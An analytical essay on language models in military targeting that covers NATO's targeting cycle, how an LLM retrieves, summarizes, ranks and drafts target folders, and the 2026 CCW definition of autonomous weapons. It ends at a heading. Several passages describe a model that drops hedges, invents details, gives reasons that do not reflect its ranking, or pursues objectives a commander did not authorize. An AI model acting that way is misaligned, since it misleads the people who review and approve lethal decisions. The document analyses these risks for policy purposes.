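# Where autonomy begins when language models support military targeting decisions

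## The targeting process and what language models do in it

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, select a weapon or other means, carry out the attack and assess the result. Military staffs have used computers for parts of this work for decades. More recently they have added language models, which are general-purpose AI models that read and write text, often process images as well, and can call other software. The models search and summarize intelligence reports, rank candidate targets and draft the file that a person then approves, but they do not release weapons. Governments have spent years discussing rules for autonomous weapons, which attack without such approval, and most uses of language models appear to fall outside those discussions. Whether human approval is the right dividing line depends largely on how much judgment the person exercises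 in giving it.

In a hypothetical case, an intelligence officer asks a language model for likely missile-repair sites in one district. The model returns five addresses, with a paragraph of reasons for the top one, a vehicle workshop at the edge of a town. A commander reads the paragraph and presses "approve", and an aircraft bombs the workshop. In one sense the commander selected the target, because the commander could have refused it. But the model had narrowed the choice from several thousand buildings to five, and the commander knew about the workshop only what the paragraph contained.

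### From first sighting to damage assessment

Armed forces treat selection as a series of decisions. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase cycle, and the workshop would go through every phase if the staff had time.

Phase 1 takes place before anyone considers the workshop as a target. The North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves broad target sets, such as an enemy's ballistic missile forces. The operation's commander turns the political aims into military objectives and guidance. If missile forces are not among the approved sets, the staff must go back to the Council before considering the workshop further.

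Then a drone films a truck with what looks like a launch rail driving through the workshop gate. This begins phase 2, target development. Analysts record the building's identity, location, function, significance and description. They work out how losing it would affect the enemy's missile force and how the enemy might make up the loss, and store all this in an electronic target folder. After intelligence staff check the folder's accuracy, the workshop goes on a list of candidate targets. A validation board, with operations, intelligence and legal staff, then considers whether the target serves the commander's objectives, the sources are credible and an attack would be lawful.

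The main legal test at this point is distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. If the workshop also repairs the town's buses, its status needs closer study. In case of doubt, NATO presumes that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation to that presumption on the ground that customary law contains no such rule, so two allies could classify the same object differently on the same evidence.

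If the board validates the workshop, specialists in phase 3 work out which weapon would be suitable and estimate the harm to people and buildings nearby. The estimate is used in the proportionality test, which requires that the civilian harm the attacker expects not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. NATO describes the estimation method as an aid to the commander's judgement and not a replacement for it, and armed forces now tell the public roughly the same about AI. In phase 4 the commander ranks and approves the targets. The resulting list is a formal order to the air, land and sea commands to engage them, so the "approve" button in the invented case fits most naturally in this phase.

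Phase 5 is the mission. The air command plans the sortie, and before the attack someone must positively identify the workshop, confirming what it is and where it is. The rule of precautions applies in every phase but is most pressing in this one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, sets out the part of the rule called target verification. Under Article 57 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also choose means that avoid or minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. In phase 6, analysts examine the damage to the building, to its function and to the missile force that depended on it, then recommend another strike or take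 the workshop off the list.

In practice, the phases of targeting overlap, run backwards and sometimes happen at once, according to *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof 2018), which draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. Studying an enemy system well enough to produce a good target folder can take many months. A force that starts a war without such studies may run out of prepared targets within days or weeks, which helps explain why software that produces folders quickly appeals to planners.

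All this is deliberate targeting: the staff know of the target in advance and plan to attack it at a set time or on call. Now suppose that the truck drives out of the workshop before the strike, with a missile on its rail. The staff switch to dynamic targeting, for targets that appear or turn up again during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours. A shorter sequence takes over, often called the kill chain:

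- Find and fix: sensors detect the truck, and staff establish what it is and its exact position.
- Track: a drone keeps it in view and watches for civilians.
- Target: staff check the restrictions, pick a weapon and obtain final approval.
- Engage, exploit and assess: the attack takes place, and staff follow up any opening it creates and examine the result.

NATO publishes sample guidance for almost exactly this case. Forces are to engage a loaded Scud launcher immediately, with any available asset and on the joint commander's authority, if it is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure. The legal tests do not change, but Sari points out that staff apply the selection criteria less formally and in far less time.

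Sari concludes from the doctrine that target selection progressively narrows a list of candidates. Political, operational, intelligence and legal criteria each remove some until a few remain, and a machine could in principle take over any one of these steps. Eight years earlier, Ekelhof had argued that people worried about control over weapons should look harder at target development, where no weapon is yet involved. Ekelhof put the share of targeting done by intelligence personnel at roughly 85 to 90 percent, which is an informed impression and not a measurement. If it is close to right, software that supports intelligence staff operates where most of the narrowing happens. In the invented case, the commander made the last cut, from five buildings to one, but no person examined what was removed in the much larger cut from several thousand to five.

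### Three kinds of software

Decision-support software goes back to the 1970s, and by 2018 NATO forces had programs that estimated weapon effects and collateral damage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that the word "AI" now covers so many different systems that a criticism of one often fails to apply to another. Systems used in targeting can be workably distinguished by their inputs and outputs.

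| Software | What goes in | What comes out | For the workshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detector | Video, satellite or radar images | Labelled objects, each with a confidence value | "Launcher, 0.83" at the gate |
| Scoring system | Recorded features of people or places | One score for each person or place | A high rank among the district's buildings |
| Language model | An instruction plus text, often also images | Text, including commands to other software | A paragraph of reasons and a draft folder |

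Developers train an image detector on pictures in which people have marked the objects of interest. It can then find only those kinds of objects in new pictures. Its reliability depends heavily on how well the training pictures match the battlefield. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises a detector trained on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this equals less than ten hours of film. The comparison shows that the number is smaller than it sounds, though it is a little unfair because well-chosen stills vary more than consecutive frames do.

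A scoring system works on records. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* names logistic regression among the methods that could support planning, and it is about the simplest example. The software computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

where each x is a recorded feature, such as night-time lorry traffic, each w is a weight fitted to past examples, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability that the building repairs missiles. Somebody then picks a threshold. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 produces more targets and normally a larger share of mistakes, so the threshold is a decision about how much error to accept, even if it looks like a technical setting. With people the features can be phone contacts, social-media links and changes of address, as in reports on the Israeli system Lavender.

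Testers can run detectors and scoring systems on cases whose answers they already know and count the errors, although known answers may be scarce for a question like "does this person belong to an armed group?" A language model has no fixed set of outputs. It can summarize an intercepted call accurately but rank buildings wrongly, so its error rate on one task is weak evidence about its error rate on the other.

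### How a language model fits into targeting software

A language model produces text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, given everything in its input, and software then adds one of the likely ones to the text. Training fixes the model's internal numbers well before anyone uses it, so the model alone has no information about yesterday's drone footage. Engineers therefore place it inside a larger program that assembles the input and handles the output. Armed forces publish little about how their own versions work, but commercial software of this type generally works as follows.

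For retrieval, the program cuts the stored reports into passages, and a smaller model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the officer asks about missile repair, the program also turns the question into a vector q and compares it with each passage vector d, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, q·d / (|q||d|). It copies the passages with the highest values, perhaps the top twenty, into the model's input. Alternatively, the model writes a database query and the program runs it. Either way, information that retrieval misses cannot affect the answer. If the report that the workshop went back to repairing buses in March ranks twenty-first, the model writes its paragraph without it.

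The model summarizes by generating a shorter text from the retrieved passages. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes language-processing systems that might sift and combine intercepted communications in several languages, work for which armies rarely have enough linguists. Small changes in wording can mislead the reader. For example, the model might shorten an analyst's "possibly a launch rail" to "a launch rail", and the reader would have no reason to check the original. The model can also add a detail that no passage contains.

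*Ranking.* The officer supplies criteria, the program adds the candidates, and the model returns them in order with reasons. Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* retells an unnamed American official's account of roughly this use, in which staff give a model a list of possible targets to analyze. The source is thin and second-hand, but the use it describes is technically ordinary. Unlike a scoring system, the model does not apply a fixed formula with weights that can be inspected, and rewording the request or reordering the candidates can change the ranking. The reasons are also generated text, and may not describe the computation that put the workshop first.

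A target folder is easy for a language model to draft because it has standard fields. The program gives the model the template and the retrieved passages, and the model fills in identity, location, function, significance and description. A careful design ties each statement to its source and leaves a field empty when the sources contain nothing for it. Without these safeguards, the folder reads as complete and fluent even when the sources have gaps, and a reviewer has trouble telling a well-supported target from a poorly supported one.

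*Calls to other software.* Engineers give the model a list of named functions and the inputs each one needs. When a function would help, the model writes a short structured command, such as the name of the collateral-damage program followed by the workshop's coordinates and a type of bomb. The surrounding program recognizes the command, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then continues from that result, and this loop can repeat many times without a person in between. A language model can use it to start an image detector on fresh footage, look up the no-strike list or request an optimization program's best pairing of weapons and targets. The technique works the same way for a function that looks up a map and one that sends coordinates to a weapon, so the limits depend on which functions the engineers connect and what permissions they attach.

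One model can serve at so many points because nearly every phase of the cycle takes in and produces documents. Guidance, intelligence reports, folders, lists, legal advice, orders and damage assessments are all text or easily become text, so moving the model from one to another takes a new instruction, not retraining. *Conversational AI as a Cognitive Accelerator* (Delaporte, 2026) describes operators who query large databases in plain language and have the software draft courses of action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) mentions an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing the munition to destroy a given target.

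This versatility creates a risk that narrower software mostly avoids. Much of the cycle's safety comes from different people checking the same target at different stages. If the same model drafts the folder in phase 2 and then summarizes it for the lawyer and again for the commander, a "possibly" omitted from the folder will also be missing from both summaries, and the reviewers' agreement will be weaker evidence than it seems.

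### The person between the model and the weapon

A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends a decision on the use of force but does not itself apply force. Blanchard and Bruun divide what such systems do into describing, predicting and recommending, and a language model can do all three in a single answer. An autonomous weapon system is one that can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. An example is the Phalanx gun, which ships have carried since 1980 to shoot at incoming missiles, mostly where there are no civilians. A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, whereas somebody has to believe a decision-support system's error and act on it before it can do so.

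Some equipment can belong to either category. The Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun think this casts doubt on a fixed division between the two categories, since a system's category can depend on its configuration and on orders. American policy also has an intermediate class, semi-autonomous weapons. Sari quotes the Pentagon's definition of these as weapons intended to engage only targets "that have been selected by an operator". The bomb that hit the workshop fits that definition only if the commander's press of a button counts as selecting the target.

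Commanders tend to treat the point as settled. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* treats the distinction between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it as critical. The American admiral Brad Cooper, quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026), wrote in March 2026 that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools can turn processes of hours or even days into seconds. These two statements are compatible if AI shortens only the search for the workshop, but much harder to reconcile if it also shortens the commander's review.

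Two terms describe what can go wrong with the review. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation, or to rely on its failure to flag something, despite other available evidence. For example, a reviewer may not check for a school beside the workshop if the draft folder doesn't mention one. Nominal approval is a human approval that the procedure requires but that adds no independent check of the target. Automation bias can lead to nominal approval, and Blanchard and Bruun warn of a human who becomes a "passive approver". But a sceptical officer who has twenty seconds and no access to the original footage can also give only nominal approval. Better training might reduce automation bias, but it would not give that officer the time or footage needed to check the target.

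The main international forum for these questions is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty adopted in 1980 and in force since 1983. It restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, which meets in Geneva. Paragraph 25 of the group's September 2026 report gives a working characterization of such systems. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can keep a definition out of the text, including one broad enough to cover the software that put the workshop on the commander's screen.

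## What the CCW text counts as an autonomous weapon

The Group of Governmental Experts adopted its report on 4 September 2026, the last day of its three-year mandate. Paragraph 25 characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems in an opening sentence and three sub-paragraphs, (a) to (c). Pakistan's delegate reminded the group that week that the paragraph prohibits nothing by itself. The prohibitions and restrictions come in later paragraphs, but they apply only to systems that fit the characterization, so a few words in paragraph 25 can exempt a whole class of systems.

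Delegates argued over the wording until the final evening, and their statements are good evidence of what they meant by it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the 31 August debate, which opened the final session. Speech-recognition software produces these transcripts, and the UN does not treat them as official records, so paraphrasing speakers is safer than quoting them.

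### The opening sentence and its drafts

Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, gives the adopted CCW wording. It describes a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", both "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

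Almost every part of the sentence changed as the draft was revised. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft known as the rolling text and updated it between sessions. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises the US Congress, quotes the November 2024 version. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) is the December 2025 version, and Sari quotes the June 2026 version.

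| Version | Weapons and components | What the system does to a target |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "an integrated combination" | "identify and/or select", and engage |
| December 2025 | "a functionally integrated combination" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | a combination with "functionally integrated technological components" | "can identify, select, and engage" |
| September 2026 (adopted) | a combination "operating together" | "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging", with loss of life |

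The phrase "functionally integrated" disappeared from the text only in the last week. In Sari's reading, it had excluded loosely related equipment, because a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to operate. For example, a military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station would not have been part of the weapon.

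Several delegations disliked the phrase. Israel's delegate feared it would cover external sources of information that a weapon relies on, and proposed referring instead to weapons and "their integral" components. The American delegate wanted it to be clear that the system as a whole, and not any single component, identifies, selects and engages targets. India was concerned that many of the components are ordinary civilian technology. Russia's delegate, however, found the phrase an elegant compromise. Russia wanted the text to cover weapons whose launcher, target-selection equipment and command elements are in separate units, as well as those that combine everything in one device.

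The Chair replaced the phrase with "operating together". According to Sari, the Chair told the group on 31 August that the new words conveyed the same meaning and avoided a term that delegations understood in different ways.

Sari doubts that the meaning is the same. Engineers deliberately integrate a launcher with its missile, but sensors, analysis software and weapons can operate together much more loosely. In a military network, one drone's footage might pass through an analysis program to an artillery battery in the morning, and another drone and program might supply the same battery in the afternoon. The combination that counts as the autonomous weapon would then change with circumstances, and people might not be able to list its parts in advance. Sari adds that the word "capable" widens the text's scope further. Read literally, the text might cover any equipment that *could* contribute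 to identifying, selecting or engaging a target. States might then have to legally review assets that are neither weapons nor means of warfare in themselves, and Sari finds it unclear whether anyone intended that.

The first half of this argument is convincing. A network of separately built parts can be said to operate together, and it could hardly be called functionally integrated if the weapon could fire without most of them. The step from the network to its individual parts is weaker. Grammatically, the requirement to be capable of all three functions applies to the combination. An image detector that can only identify things does not meet that requirement alone. It can be part of an autonomous weapon system only if the chain it belongs to can proceed to an attack without an operator's intervention.

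The debate also offers some support for the Chair. In the United Nations transcript for the afternoon of 31 August, New Zealand's delegate explains that what mattered about "functionally integrated" was that weapons and components operate together to enable the three functions. That is close to the wording the group adopted, so at least one delegation understood the old phrase the way the new one reads. Still, future negotiators will start from the words in the report, and they could adopt Sari's looser reading.

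### What the system must be capable of

The December and June drafts used "can" where the adopted text uses "is capable of". India and Israel preferred "designed to", and China proposed describing these systems as both designed to kill people and able to do so. The convention has precedents for a design test. Its protocol on incendiary weapons covers munitions "primarily designed" to set fires or burn people. India's delegate acknowledged that the word "primarily" had caused disputes and wanted "designed to" without it.

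Norway's delegate objected that design intent is hard to prove. Most weapons are built to produce a physical effect that can serve several purposes, so a test of intent to kill would limit the text mainly to anti-personnel systems. Switzerland's delegate said such a test would shift attention from what a system can do to what its maker says it is for.

The Chair agreed with them in a set of understandings read into the record of a formal meeting before the group adopted the report on 4 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them in the sentence, including the manner of engagement. The purpose the system was designed for and its primary function do not matter. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria and had not adopted them. So marketing a system as a decision aid does not take it out of paragraph 25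 if it can carry out all three functions unaided.

A system must identify, select and engage targets to count. Under the November 2024 wording, "identify and/or select", a system could also qualify by selecting and engaging targets that someone or something else had identified. Norway's delegate described giving up that alternative as a big concession, while Italy's delegate welcomed a text that required autonomy across all three functions. South Africa also wanted to require that the system can "positively" identify a target, hoping this would make accountability clearer. Norway replied that this would exempt systems that identify targets badly, which it considered more worrying. The adopted sentence does not include "positively".

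The three verbs describe a simpler process than NATO's, which narrows the candidates in phases. Paragraph 25 uses only the word "selecting" for this narrowing, and delegates mostly discussed selecting as done by either a person or a system. Neither description fits well when software removes thousands of candidates and a person removes the last four.

The most stubborn dispute was over whether the description should refer to loss of life. The group's mandate concerns *lethal* systems, and Russia's delegate argued that a description that didn't mention death would exceed the mandate by covering systems that only destroy infrastructure. Russia proposed "causing death to a person", while the United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". France and Austria replied that the law of war has no category of lethality. Norway's delegate objected that if a system counted only when someone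 died, nobody could classify it until after it had fired.

The group settled this by combining two provisions. The opening sentence now mentions loss of life, but only as something the system must be able to cause. Under sub-paragraph (b), in the version that delegates debated, a system is not excluded just because a particular use of it injures people or damages objects without killing anyone. The Chair's understandings of 4 September are consistent with this, since they include any system with the described capability when someone uses it. An autonomous drone that can kill is therefore still a lethal autonomous weapon system when it destroys an empty lorry. New Zealand had warned on 31 August that if the opening sentence mentioned lethality, the text would have to make clear that it referred to a capability.

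Sub-paragraph (c) leaves the whole characterization without prejudice to future understandings, so states may later modify it or include or exclude particular types of system. For Pakistan and Sweden, this was a reason to accept imperfect wording. Norway was also reassured by it, but cautioned that a ceiling is hard to raise once set.

### A specific target or a kind of target

The sentence's last phrase and sub-paragraph (a) both concern human intervention, and how this forum treats decision support will depend mainly on how people read them. Someone always intervenes at some stage, if only by building the weapon and switching it on. Sub-paragraph (a) specifies which interventions matter.

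The version on the screen on 31 August had two sentences. Under the first, a system stays within the characterization even if a human designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Under the second, a system falls outside it when the personnel who plan, decide upon or carry out the attack determine the specific target, or specific group of targets, that the system is to engage. If an officer sends a drone to search a valley and strike any missile launcher, the drone is within the characterization under the first sentence, because the officer has set the target's characteristics but the drone finds and chooses the launcher. If the officer selects one launcher on a video feed and the drone flies to it, the drone is outside the characterization under the second sentence.

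The phrase "group of targets" was a problem because an instruction can define a group by its individual objects or by their shared characteristics. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave the example of tanks. If the phrase could mean tanks in general, a weapon that picked out its own tanks would fall outside the characterization. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" to make clear that people must have settled on each individual object, and Austria, Bangladesh, Colombia and others agreed. Pakistan's delegate said that armed forces usually define groups by characteristics, so if such a group counted as specific, the second sentence would undo the first and the characterization would cover very little. Pakistan preferred the Chair's earlier suggestion, from March, which said that the personnel "chooses" the specific target or targets and did not mention groups.

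The Chair kept "specific group of targets" and used the recorded understandings of 4 September to try to remove the ambiguity. Under those understandings, the expression means a grouping that the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category or class, within which the system determines which objects to identify, select and engage, falls under the first sentence and does not exclude the system. This gives Pakistan and the ICRC most of what they had asked for, but only in a statement by the Chair, and a state that prefers a wider exclusion can still cite the wording of the report.

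Brazil raised a separate problem about time. Some loitering munitions, which are weapons that circle over an area before they strike, can search for one specific target for hours or even days. By then, a lorry that was alone on a road may be parked outside a clinic. Delegates had written the second sentence largely to exclude fire-and-forget missiles, which reach their targets quickly. Brazil wanted it to apply only if personnel also determine the time and circumstances of the engagement. Ireland, Switzerland, Panama and Nigeria supported this, and Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment degrades as the weapon operates for longer and over a wider area. The Chair's understandings do not mention time, so choosing a target days before the attack seems to satisfy them.

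The drafting leaves unsettled how the opening sentence, which is about what a system can do, relates to the second sentence of sub-paragraph (a), which is about what people did before an attack. The Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has manual and auto-fire modes. It always has the capability described in the opening sentence, but in manual mode an operator determines the specific target. The Chair asked for the provisions to be read together, which probably means that Patriot falls within the characterization in auto-fire mode but not in manual mode. Norway's delegate was content to call the relation between the two sentences constructive ambiguity and leave it for later work to resolve.

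The meaning of "determine" is also unsettled. Neither the debate nor the Chair's understandings set a minimum amount of time, information or thought for determining a target. An officer who accepts a program's suggestion in twenty seconds does so, at least formally, just as one who studies a building for a month does. The Chair's phrase "have themselves determined" could support an argument that the faster officer has not really determined the target. But the Chair used the phrase to answer a question about groups and categories, so treating it as a standard for human review would be optimistic.

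### The American definitions

The US Department of Defense has its own definitions in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in January 2023. Under the directive, a weapon system counts as autonomous if it can select and engage targets with no more help from an operator after someone has switched it on. Systems that an operator supervises and can override also count. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. As Sari notes, the directive defines an operator as a person, so software cannot make that selection.

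| | Paragraph 25 | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | Identifying, selecting and engaging | Selecting and engaging |
| Test | What the combination is capable of | Autonomous: what the system can do. Semi-autonomous: what it is intended to do |
| Loss of life | The system must be capable of causing it | Not part of either definition |
| People choose a specific target or group | Outside the text | Semi-autonomous, and still subject to the directive |

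The two texts draw nearly the same main distinction. "Specific target groups" in the directive serves the same purpose as "specific group of targets" in paragraph 25, and the directive treats homing missiles much as the Geneva delegates wanted to treat fire-and-forget weapons. But paragraph 25 excludes any weapon whose target a person has chosen, whereas the Pentagon puts such weapons in a second category to which some of the directive's requirements still apply.

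The directive is also more explicit about how much a machine may do before a person selects a target. A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, prioritize selected targets and time the shot, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The operator may therefore choose from targets the weapon has found, but the directive's definitions do not specify how much the operator must know about them. Paragraph 25 does not specify this either, and it is less detailed about what the machine may do.

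### Control, judgement and predictability

The Chair summarized the report's adopted elements the following week, at a preparatory meeting for the convention's Review Conference. According to the transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the elements require control and human judgement for systems that fall within paragraph 25, to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict. They also specify how people exercise that control and judgement, and list measures to support it.

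Paragraph 36 contains such measures. During the final session, delegates described the draft measures as a responsible human chain of command, human authorization for major changes to a mission's parameters, a way to deactivate the system in good time, and limits on targets and operating conditions. The United Nations transcript for 3 September records that the Chair replaced "substantially" with "material" in the description of these changes, as the more precise term. A material change might be a new search area or a new class of target.

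The word order in "control and human judgement" was a compromise. Cuba wanted the paragraph on characterization to mention "meaningful human control" throughout a system's life cycle, and the African states wanted human judgement to precede and inform control. The United Kingdom defended the group's wording, arguing that people exercise judgement and bear legal responsibility, while states put controls on their systems so that those people can comply with the law. None of these positions requires a person to approve every attack, which would leave little autonomy for the text to regulate.

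Paragraph 39(c), on predictability and explainability, was also softened in the last days. On 31 August, Turkey asked for the word "adequately" to be restored before the requirement of predictability and reliability. On 3 September, the Chair changed a duty in paragraph 39 to ensure an understanding of the system into a duty to ensure that the system *can be* understood, because understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. Some delegations complained that certain terms in the paragraph had no agreed meaning in the law of war. The Chair kept them and added an explanation of what they required. According to the Chair's summary of the adopted report, people must be able to understand a system's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

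With this change, a manufacturer can satisfy the duty to make a system understandable with documentation, training courses and test results. A duty to ensure understanding would have required someone to check that the officer who launches the system knows what it will probably do over a crowded town.

Nigeria's delegate noted with approval that the draft also provided for reducing automation bias. Automation bias is most obviously a danger when a person reviews a machine's recommendation, but the provision does not apply to such a system if the person's choice of target takes it outside paragraph 25.

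Several observers thought the group had weakened the controls in exchange for its definition. Morales (2026) described the outcome this way in *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas*, an article in the Spanish newspaper Público, and the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that wording on human control and protection had been removed. The Chair did remove one paragraph on 3 September. Some delegations rejected "shall" in it because that is treaty language, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the loss. Austria's delegate later complained that a few delegations had proposed changes, some of them fundamental, at the last minute.

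Turkey joined the consensus with a long list of reservations, which its delegate read out on 4 September. In Turkey's understanding:

- the elements create no new legal obligations, and a "must" in the text binds a state only as far as that state's existing obligations do, which for Turkey exclude those of the 1977 protocol;
- paragraph 25 is descriptive and leaves future understandings open;
- paragraph 36(d) does not prevent a system from acting autonomously within mission parameters that a human being authorized beforehand, for instance to navigate or protect itself;
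- references to control and human judgement set no new standard and do not require constant direct human control.

Turkey added that the group's work should not become the basis of a binding instrument. Most of these points limit the report's legal effect without changing the characterization. The reading of paragraph 36(d) goes further, because it allows one early authorization to cover a lot of later activity by the machine.

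In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) called paragraph 25 a workable and principled definition and the foundation for all the provisions that follow, and asked states not to weaken it or reduce its scope. At the final session, it repeated that the paragraph was a package that states could not dilute any further. Its proposals would all have closed loopholes for weapons that select among targets, and on 31 August it did not ask for the text to cover software that helps a person select them.

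### What states said about decision support

In the morning debate on paragraph 25 on 31 August, several delegates from different camps described the line that excludes decision-support software, though none mentioned such software by name. France's delegate, who supported the text as a basis for an instrument, said that systems with autonomy in only one part of targeting fall outside it, and that when a human does the targeting, the ordinary law of war applies instead of the new text. Chile valued the second sentence of sub-paragraph (a) because it distinguishes autonomous weapons from other uses of automation and AI in which a human still identifies or engages the target. Israel's delegate saw consensus that a weapon is not a lethal autonomous weapon system when a human exercises judgement and selects its target.

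*Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), draws a similar distinction. Its example is a computer vision system that draws a human operator's attention to notable objects but cannot respond to them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) likewise concluded that an earlier draft of the characterization did not cover decision-support systems. Neither the capability test nor the removal of "functionally integrated" clearly overturns that conclusion, because a system still falls outside the characterization if the attacking personnel determine the specific target.

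A few speakers made points that favor the opposite view. Cuba's delegate argued that determining a target in the planning phase does not guarantee meaningful human control during selection and engagement, especially in a changing environment. INHR, a non-governmental organization that had convened experts on military AI, warned that a system can remain nominally under human control while pursuing objectives in ways the commander did not intend or authorize. Russia insisted on covering distributed weapons, which have target selection and command functions in separate units. This would bring some targeting software within the description if no person intervened between that software and the weapon. But these speakers were still discussing weapon systems, and none of them proposed a rule for a program that only drafts target files.

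The omission seems to have been deliberate, at least in effect. States that wanted a broad text concentrated on weapons that search for their own targets. The group also needed the consent of states that wanted a narrow text, and these were unlikely to accept an extension to intelligence software, on which they depend far more widely. Although the draft leaves the subject out, the programme published by UNODA (2026) lists a side event on 1 September with military AI "beyond weapons" in its title.

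### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only make recommendations. It asked the convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, to endorse the elements and to decide by consensus how the work should continue. Before the conference opened, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity.

Support for a treaty was wide by then. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from Automated Decision Research, reports that more than 70 states held that position a year later. Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument in *98 States support a legally binding instrument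 on autonomous weapons*. The two counts measure different things, since a state can want a treaty in principle without accepting this draft as its basis. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called in 2023 for a binding ban by 2026 on autonomous weapons that function without human control and cannot comply with the law of war. During the conference, the ICRC urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

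Austria had argued most firmly for a treaty at the preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate said that another mandate to deliberate would solve none of the outstanding issues and that states should negotiate a protocol, an additional treaty under the convention. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and many other European states had joined Brazil's statement of 31 August, which described the draft as a sufficient basis for negotiating an instrument but did not commit them to a binding one. A few days later, France's delegate stressed that the group had no mandate to negotiate a treaty and that the text was a compilation of elements for a possible instrument. The United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that would build on the report and preserve the consensus.

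Russia welcomed the report but opposed what Austria wanted to do with it. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI, that there were no convincing arguments for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Russia hoped for a new mandate that would keep the group as a forum for discussion. The American delegation had been constructive about the text in September. Its main reservation was that any statement presented as law must be accurate for states that belong to different treaties. But in November it was among the opponents of a treaty mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

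The conference gave the group a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument, with meetings in 2027. This goes a step beyond the previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument. It does not commit states to a treaty, and it leaves the instrument's legal force undecided, so the result could be a protocol or a political declaration. Sub-paragraph (c) allows the negotiators to revisit the characterization and, in principle, extend it to software that generates targets for a person to approve. Doing so would require consensus, including the agreement of the governments that have just refused to commit to a treaty on weapons that operate without any human involvement.

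## Applying the definition to a language model in the targeting process

Delegates wrote paragraph 25 with drones and missiles in mind, so applying it to a program that mostly produces text takes some interpretation. The six set-ups below involve the same language model and vehicle workshop but differ in what people do between the model's output and the explosion.

- A, summary: an officer has already chosen the workshop, and the model summarizes the intelligence on it.
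- B, checked proposal: the model proposes the workshop, and an analyst studies the drone footage and the original reports before anyone approves the attack.
- C, quick approval: the model proposes the workshop, and an officer approves it within seconds after reading only the model's paragraph. Staff then plan the mission and an aircrew flies it.
- D, quick approval with a direct link: as in C, but the officer's click sends the coordinates to a weapon already in the air, which strikes without further human action.
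- E, veto: an officer sets a category, missile-repair sites in one district. The model picks the buildings and assigns a weapon to each, and the attack goes ahead after sixty seconds unless somebody objects.
- F, no human action: an officer sets the category and switches the system on, and nobody acts after that.

The ordinary law of armed conflict applies to all six. Systems covered by paragraph 25 would also come under the expert group's special rules. According to the ICRC's summary of the July draft, paragraph 32 prohibited using such a system if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Paragraph 39(c) added requirements, including traceability.

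### Four questions

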